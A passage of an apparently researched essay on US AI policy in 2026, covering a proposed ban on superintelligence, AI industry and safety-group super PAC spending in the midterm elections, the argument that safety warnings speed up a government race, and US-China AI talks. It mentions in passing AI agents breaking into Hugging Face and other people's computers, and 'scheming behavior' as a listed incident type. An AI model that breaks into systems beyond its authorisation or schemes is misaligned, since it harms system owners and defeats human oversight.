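| Advanced AI | At least 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who can change the threshold | The new secretary, every year | The energy secretary, if Congress approves |
| Superintelligence | Banned permanently | Defined and studied |
| Main penalty | Up to 20 years in prison | At least $1 million a day |

The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", according to Congress Docket. These overlap with the traits that Sanders and Casar want to ban, but Hawley and Blumenthal would collect evidence about them first. This approach suits a legislator who thinks the danger is real but doubts that anyone can define it yet.

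Its main weakness is its definition of deployment. In the text on Congress.wiki, a developer deploys a system by releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for a year without deploying it, and testing before release would come too late if the most dangerous use of AI is to build better AI inside a laboratory.

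### Before and after the November election

An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Sanders wanted the bill to influence the election campaign. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. The sponsors also said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams.

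Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Safety campaigners did not all support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In the same month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

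Democrats won both chambers in November, and the day after the election Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda from "day 1". The bill will still be hard to enact. It lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and many more to override a veto by President Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence.

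In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would stop only recursive self-improvement until people had better control of AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. This is a more realistic request, but it would need better drafting than the September bill, which Reason notes uses the term once and never defines it. Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as models building better versions of themselves without human input. A company could evade a law based on that description by having one engineer approve each step. A law that covered any use of AI in AI research would make most programmers in the industry criminals. The disclosure and audits that Trahan reportedly wants would also need a definition, but a mistake there would only create unnecessary paperwork.

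### China, small projects and lost cures

Opponents argue that a ban would not work and would cost a lot. Their main objection to a national pause is that China would carry on. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Americans could do the same again. The comparison supports negotiating, but not pausing first as the bill would, because Reagan did not stop building missiles before he negotiated. The sponsors would have a better answer if the pause began only when China accepted a similar one, though this would let either country block it.

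A ban could also fail at home. The government could fairly easily enforce a limit of 10^25 operations against the largest companies, because their data centres are enormous and their locations are well known. But under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s could train the virus-designing model in about ten weeks, and a cluster that small would be hard to find. The ban on precursor traits would therefore be easier to enforce against famous companies than against someone who wanted a weapon. Still, a ban can be useful without stopping everyone, as laws against murder are, and one that stopped only the largest projects would cover the most likely route to superintelligence.

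Supporters of a ban tend to underrate its drawbacks. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that after Ansari's post, a user who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered medical research could save his life. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He is right about programs like AlphaFold, which needed far less computing power than the threshold. But a hospital laboratory that relied on a large general model could not get a better one until the pause ended, and might lose the one it had if officials found a banned trait in it.

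The supporters' answer depends on how large the risk is. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Tegmark told CBS News that people are much more likely than not to lose control within a few decades if the race continues unchecked. These are judgements, but anyone who accepts either should be willing to wait years for better medical AI. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 10% risk that a healthy person would refuse, but neither has a say while the companies decide alone.

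## Money and voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to shape the November campaign, but the AI industry had been putting money into that campaign for more than a year. Some people think this money makes engagement hopeless. They expect an industry that can outspend any safety group to unseat the few legislators who write strict laws and frighten the others into writing weak ones.

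In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Brown lost, and the next Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. Investors in AI copied this method and used some of the same staff. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, also speaks for the largest AI super PAC (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

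### Leading the Future and Public First

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave another $25 million. The network spends on Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission.

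Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. They want stronger safeguards and have fought attempts to override state laws. Their network includes several super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this arrived in ten days.

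Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The first gift was at most a quarter of the nonprofit's total at the end of June, and the second would have raised Anthropic's share to no more than 40%. Scripps News attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, but it seems to have compared the company's total through July with the nonprofit's total through June.

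The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some regulation and want to protect children online. Carson would accept a comprehensive federal law that overrides state laws. The networks mostly disagree about how strict a national law should be and whether states may go further. Neither network campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

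### What each count of the money includes

Journalists have published very different totals. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) used a June tally by OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, of federal filings. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also used federal records but counted both networks. The largest totals come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

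| Amount spent | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $23.5 million | Leading the Future alone, to June | Michigan Public |
| At least $44 million | Both networks, on candidates for Congress, to the end of June | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, in primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, on House and Senate seats | Stan |
| At least $117 million | Both networks: $63 million by Public First's own count, and at least $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |

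*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. That leaves $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million figure. The $117 million figure is probably higher because it includes more than races for Congress. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida.

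Claims about money raised need similar care. In June, Michigan Public reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million. But Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) says the network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million. Bloomberg describes the $140 million as "committed", and donors can withdraw commitments. Elon Musk spent at least $445 million on the same elections, far more than even the highest total.

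### Alex Bores's primary in New York

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's disclosure law for large AI developers. Bores was one of several Democrats running for a safe seat in Manhattan, and was far behind the leading candidates. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the act than the one the governor signed, which the group accepts. Vlasto accused him of serving effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and includes many people worried about AI.

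Think Big spent a little over $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, although one of Palantir's founders donates to Leading the Future. This line of attack suggests that the network did not expect Manhattan Democrats to reject a candidate for supporting AI regulation.

Bores's supporters spent far more than Think Big. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts their total at over $19 million, including more than $13 million from a Public First super PAC, $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism. Later reports put Public First's share at about $15 million. But Micah Lasher, the favourite, had at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. With Think Big's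 money, that comes to about $18 million, so outside spending on the two sides was fairly even.

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. He might well have won even if no AI group had spent anything.

The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave him a 10% chance of winning in November and 31% on the day before the vote. Public First's money and a lot of friendly press coverage arrived in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the attack.

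The industry also gained little from the winner. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants to pause the building of data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future failed if it wanted to replace a supporter of regulation with an ally. Whether it frightened other legislators is harder to tell, because election results don't show if a legislator has quietly dropped a bill.

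The victory also damaged Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The primary was also a warning to safety groups, which spent more than $19 million without winning a single seat.

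### The November results

Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress, and 10 of them (59%) won. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still undecided when Bloomberg counted. By these percentages alone, the industry won easily.

White explains how a super PAC can achieve a high success rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

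Leading the Future spent its money in a similar way, putting about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Bloomberg describes many of its candidates as having little record on AI. Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The 85% therefore mostly reflects how Leading the Future chose its candidates.

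Its most expensive competitive race in November was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote. Bloomberg puts the spending at more than $4.1 million, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* counts only the roughly $2 million from American Mission. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost.

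Public First's best-known winners were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act. Wiener's win is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since San Francisco reliably elects Democrats. Rutinel's win is stronger evidence because his district is competitive and he made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. Both men know how to write an AI bill and which parts lobbyists will try to remove. That experience may make them more useful to a safety group than several members who are grateful for its support but unfamiliar with AI bills, though new House members seldom control which bills reach the floor.

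### A national swing

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans certainly did badly. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that the election was a referendum on President Trump, and that voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats. Most voters also disapproved of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. This discontent helped Democrats who had hardly mentioned AI as well as those Public First supported.

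Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost it by at most 7, so the state moved against Republicans by between 18 and 25 points in two years. A $4.8 million advertising campaign could not have caused a swing that large, and Andrews's nickname for Graham probably accounts for only a little of it. Stan reports that in *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Support for stricter rules did not protect Public First's Republicans, and Graham lost despite Leading the Future's money.

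Sherrod Brown's two elections also suggest that the national mood mattered more than advertising. The crypto industry spent heavily against him in 2024, and Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat, but Republicans did well nationally that year. In 2026, when Democrats did well, he won even though the industry spent $64 million to stop his return.

To separate the effect of AI money from the swing, a researcher would have to compare backed candidates with similar candidates of the same party who received nothing. Even that would be difficult, because both networks often chose candidates who were already likely to win.

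The results refute the claim that industry money can beat any opponent, but they don't show that money is useless, especially in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party and many voters know little about them. By White's count, crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. A state legislator considering a strict AI bill might reasonably be more afraid of a primary opponent with $8 million than of a general election.

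### What voters told the exit pollsters

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" either "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, split this figure into 23% for "crucial" and 33% for "major", but describe the question as about data centres alone. They also report that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their own community. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

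Although the question included the word "AI", the 56% does not measure support for limits on superintelligence, because voters were asked how much the subject mattered, not what they wanted done. The 56% would include both an electrician who voted for the candidate promising more data centres and someone who feared human extinction. Many others were probably thinking about their electricity bills. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who welcomed the results, said data centres stood for voters' fears about losing their jobs, rising energy prices and corruption.

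Residents who keep a data centre out of their town may not care if the company builds it in another state and trains a more powerful model there. The finding about harm is closer to the safety groups' concern, but people may have been thinking of unemployment or of chatbots that give children dangerous advice. People can expect a technology to do harm without wanting to ban it. Nazzaro and Frazin note that voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres among their concerns.

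Campaigners may still be able to use this anger. According to Stan, voters restricted or rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Large training runs need large data centres, so a town that blocks one to protect its water supply also makes the next model slightly harder to train. But people who vote for these measures have not agreed to any limit on what AI may do, and they might stop supporting the campaign if a company paid their electricity bills.

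### Hanson on what voters decide

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the masses get the policies they want, while lobbyists, agency staff, think-tank advisers and the elite media settle everything else. If he is right, industry money is most effective when voters are not paying attention.

The Texas primaries in March fit his description. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. Few voters could have known that the advertisement's funders wanted a particular AI law, so he could later vote for that law without breaking any promise his voters remembered.

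By the autumn such a bargain was riskier. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this subject more than they fear the industry's spending. If he is right, AI policy is becoming something that voters decide rather than lobbyists.

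Hanson himself thinks this would be bad. When the White House asked for advice on AI policy in 2025, he told it to do nothing. He left out his own ideas, such as insurance against losing a job to a robot and special liability for a hard takeoff, because he expected the public to hear only the answer to one question, "Is there a problem here?" If the answer was yes, he predicted, elites with little experience to guide them would fight over what to do, and their policies would be worse than nothing. He argued that governments do well with water and roads, because people can see whether those work, but badly with nuclear energy and medicine, where the benefits are harder to see.

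His warning fits what happened to SB 53. Public attention makes a law more likely without ensuring that it's a good one. Voters may want AI companies to report accidents, but hardly any would notice an amendment that exempts most thefts of a model. To satisfy an angry public, Congress could pass a law with an impressive name and let lobbyists write the exceptions.

Hanson's advice to do nothing is weaker. He based it partly on the claim that AI had shown no special risks, and he wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One reader asked whether even bad regulation might give people more time to deal with an extinction risk. A limit on training runs might, since even a clumsy one could delay a dangerous model, but a clumsy rule about hiring software only wastes money. A halt is also simple enough for the public to understand, so someone who shares Hanson's view of voters but fears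 superintelligence has a reason to campaign for the halt MIRI demands instead of a complicated audit law.

Even with voters on their side, supporters of regulation still need 60 votes in the Senate, as Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election. Donors who oppose regulation therefore have an easier task in Washington than they had in South Carolina, because they only have to help keep a large minority of senators together. But campaign money does not guarantee loyalty. Donalds won in Florida and then supported state AI laws that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

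### AI companies on both sides

Leading the Future depends on money from OpenAI's president and AI investors, and Public First has taken $40 million from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Critics say the choice is between two companies' preferred laws, and that nobody with comparable money represents people who want neither. Some suspect that Anthropic wants rules it can afford to follow and its competitors cannot, which would be a form of regulatory capture. A commenter on Transformer's article thought Bores would have had more credibility without millions from Anthropic.

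Carson told CNBC that Public First's donors also include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. A spokesman added that the group may use Anthropic's money only to educate the public about AI policy. Anthropic (2026) confirms that neither of its gifts "can be used to influence the election of any candidate". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own.

The restriction means Anthropic did not directly pay for advertisements supporting Bores. This limit matters less if Public First would have paid for public education anyway, because Anthropic's gift would then have freed other donors' money for elections. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened, since Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them.

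Anthropic's proposals are stricter than we would expect if it were trying to capture its regulators. It wants independent tests, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These rules would bind Anthropic too, and SB 53 includes only the penalties. But Anthropic also wants America to keep its lead in AI, so voters who wanted nobody to build superintelligence had no large super PAC representing them.

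## Whether warning governments speeds up the race

Weak laws and campaign money are reasons to expect governments to do too little. But a safety group could also make things worse, by convincing officials that AI will decide the future and so prompting them to try to get it first.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), published in the political magazine Palladium, makes a detailed case for this view. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, says he raised the objection in 2013 with two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time. By his account, both already knew the argument and agreed that their publicity might well speed up the research they feared, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that harm.

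### From company founders to governments

Landau-Taylor's main evidence is the history of the AI companies. DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute who met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the safety movement, also invested early. Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence inspired the founders of OpenAI. Two of them, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference only months before founding it.

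OpenAI's Sam Altman supports much of this account. He wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have wanted to needle Yudkowsky, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know what influenced that decision.

It is harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation. So large language models would probably have been built without OpenAI, though perhaps a few years later.

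Landau-Taylor expects governments to react as the founders did. Safety groups want the US government to slow private companies down, but he argues that once the government believes AI is that important, it will drive research for military purposes, as it has with every powerful technology for a hundred years. The same researchers would continue their work for a new employer, most likely the armed forces.

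The United States has also limited or given up weapons it developed. It built nuclear weapons and later negotiated limits on them. It developed biological weapons for about 25 years, until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. But both times, restraint came after the government had the weapon, so these cases offer little reassurance if the first superintelligence is fatal.

Whether a warning speeds up the race also depends a lot on which part of it officials believe. MIRI argues that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and that nobody could control it. An official who accepts both claims has no reason to race, but one who accepts only the first has a very good reason to. Unfortunately, the first is easier to believe, since anyone can watch AI write software, while losing control of a superintelligence is still a prediction.

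Landau-Taylor points out that some campaigners want export controls to preserve the West's lead, while others want a treaty with China. An official could easily take the first group to mean that America should develop AI faster.

### Whether delay brings more care

Landau-Taylor also claims that slowing AI down wouldn't help even if governments agreed to do it. He says campaigners cannot explain why people would make wiser decisions if they had more time, apart from Yudkowsky's hope of first making humans more intelligent. He thinks American institutions are getting worse. In his view Eisenhower's administration would have handled AI better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's, so a delay of five or ten years might leave the decision to a less competent government. He would rather improve governments, universities and companies in general, much like the LessWrong commenter who wanted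 to reform elections first.

A reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that delay could help. If AI is dangerous, it will probably cause accidents that do damage without killing everyone, and slower progress leaves more time to respond and fix mistakes.

Slowing AI progress could help even if Landau-Taylor is right about American government and officials never become any wiser. Suppose a legislature takes three years after the first serious accident to get a working law in place, and an uncontrollable AI arrives two years after the accident, a year before the law. If AI progressed at half the speed, the uncontrollable AI would arrive four years after the accident, and the law would be ready a year early. Institutional decline would cancel this benefit only if it made the law take more than four years.

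His objection is stronger against a delay that comes before any accident. Governments tend to act when they see what a new model can do, so slower progress on models may also delay legislation. How much a delay helps depends on whether legislators and researchers keep working during it or relax because the danger seems further away.

### What Washington has done

The idea of a state race was already circulating when Landau-Taylor wrote. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy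 to begin the Genesis Mission, which he too compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and isn't a plan to take over the leading AI laboratories, which remain private companies.

Trump moved slightly towards oversight on 2 June 2026, when he signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called it a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach. The order sets up a voluntary partnership to find and fix software weaknesses, and encourages developers to give the government access to models before release. It expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The opening paragraph of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

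The signed order gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, Trump had been due to sign the stricter version in late May but delayed after the industry and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the final order as an important step.

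In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". His administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes his complaint that artificial intelligence is "poorly and inaccurately named". So he was probably promising to support the AI industry, not to build the machine far beyond human ability that MIRI fears. But a policy of encouraging all AI would still include the dangerous kind.

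On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) summarised it the next day. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

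| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for their internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

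The auditors would start a year before Illinois requires them, which is quick for a promise made in September. But the accord isn't yet evidence of restraint, because none of the deadlines has passed.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Who is Jay Clayton?*, in the Financial Express, says that it will not work as a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. The report should therefore appear in February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that the task force had begun work by 16 October and had told AI companies to report incidents.

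Clayton's remarks are perhaps the best evidence for the backfire argument. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as repeated in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He added that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to deal with. Landau-Taylor predicted this reasoning, in which an official hears that AI is dangerous and concludes that his own country must lead.

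The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's aims, which include protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The new task force also takes over the work of the department's earlier one on state AI laws.

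By early December the government had done less than Landau-Taylor predicted. It wanted America to win, but it had left the research with private companies and asked them to check themselves. It had not slowed the companies down either, so the safety groups had not got what they wanted.

### The talks with China

The best evidence of restraint comes from diplomacy. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

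If AI agents accidentally broke into an American or Chinese power grid, the channel could give the government responsible a quick way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline would be far too slow.

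On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, outlined plans for the dialogue, in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted three days later that he had not said whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent gave the most concrete result the next day, saying that both sides had agreed to launch "no major military operation" without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.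 This promise covers more than the agreement President Biden and Xi made two years earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain what counts as major or how either country would check compliance.

The rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China threatened to retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

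These agreements cover how the two countries use AI and what they tell each other when it goes wrong. Neither country has agreed to train smaller models or to stop at any level of ability. MIRI imagined that an international halt might begin with small steps like these, but two countries could keep a hotline open while racing as fast as they can.

Chan also thought Trump was freer to approve talks because he was confident that America was ahead. If he is right, telling American officials that China is about to overtake them could make an agreement less likely, even if the purpose is to frighten them into taking AI seriously. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips and related technology. An administration that believes this should find it easier to slow down, but Bessent concluded that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

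### What caused the race

The US and Chinese governments were competing over AI before MIRI began its policy work. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Congress created a national security commission on AI the following year. The commission's final report in 2021, more than two years before MIRI turned to policy, urged the government to spend far more to stay ahead of China. The commission wasn't entirely separate from the AI safety movement, since one of its fifteen members was Jason Matheny, whom Landau-Taylor describes as a longtime effective altruist who had researched existential risk.

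Companies would also race without any help from governments. A firm that earns money from AI wants a better model before its rivals have one, whether or not anyone has warned Congress about AI. Landau-Taylor admits that he and others got this wrong in 2013. They had imagined a contest with foreign projects, similar to the space race, but what followed was mostly competition for profit between American companies.

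To show that warnings sped up the race, someone would need evidence that the profit motive and competition with China cannot explain. The clearest evidence would be a private memo in which an official who had previously ignored AI gave a safety group's briefing as the reason for funding a crash programme. Researchers could also track whether legislators whom ControlAI has briefed vote for more spending on AI development than colleagues who were equally worried beforehand but had no briefing.

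The most suggestive case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that warned about losing control of AI, urged America to stay ahead of China and predicted a government project to build superintelligence. The essays show that one person can warn about superintelligence and recommend racing for it in the same work. The congressional commission made its recommendation five months later, but the timing doesn't show that he influenced the commissioners, whose job is to assess risks from China.

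By the same standard, safety groups can't claim credit for the June order or the September accord merely because both came after years of warnings. The June order dealt with the hacking abilities of new models, and the accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers. If hacking explains the restraint better than lobbying does, rivalry with China may also be a better explanation for the racing.

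### Whether silence would have been safer

Advocates reply that officials would have noticed AI anyway. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* at LessWrong wrote that more and more people are recognizing the implications of AI progress, so varied reactions are to be expected. Governments would have learned about ChatGPT without nonprofits, but it is less clear that they would have thought about superintelligence as early as they did. If their first instinct was to race, a few years' delay might have been useful.

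The advocates also reply that if safety groups stay silent, they leave the discussion to people who want speed. If McDonogh's account of the June order is right, the industry and its allies helped cut the review period by two-thirds in less than two weeks. Sacks was still advising the president in October. He would have said just as much if a safety group had withdrawn from Washington, and officials would have heard about AI's power without hearing that nobody knows how to control it.

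The case for Landau-Taylor's advice was much stronger in 2013, when few politicians had heard of superintelligence and a publicity campaign might have given them the idea. In 2026 the American president uses the word in speeches, so keeping quiet would hide very little from his government. The danger is greater in rich countries whose leaders have so far taken little interest in AI. A briefing there might give a minister his first reason to want a superintelligence, especially if he remembers only how powerful it would be.

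## Donor-funded advisers and the public's consent

An adviser who works in a minister's office is harder to forget than a briefing. Since 2022, donors who worry about AI have paid for advisers like this in Washington. Critics say this lets a small, rich group shape policy without asking the public. Hibbard had made the same charge, contempt for democracy, against SIAI because it stayed away from government.

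### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that pays technical specialists to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Its fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including programme costs and grants to some hosts. Two fellows went to the Senate, one to the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Three went to federal agencies and the other ten to think tanks and similar nonprofits.

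Horizon then became a separate organisation. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows spend about ten weeks in part-time training on how policy-making works. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates $70,000. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. According to a listing for the 2026 class on the job site Rise, the training covers "AI and biosecurity policy debates", so Horizon has some influence over which arguments fellows hear before they start.

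The host office gets a specialist for free, and few offices in Congress have one. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign ...*, reported that as of October 2026 no House member seemed to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was hiring what looked like the first. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was almost 270 pages long. If only one person in an office has time to read it, the member will probably rely on that person's account of it, whoever pays the salary.

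### What Politico reported, and what it left open

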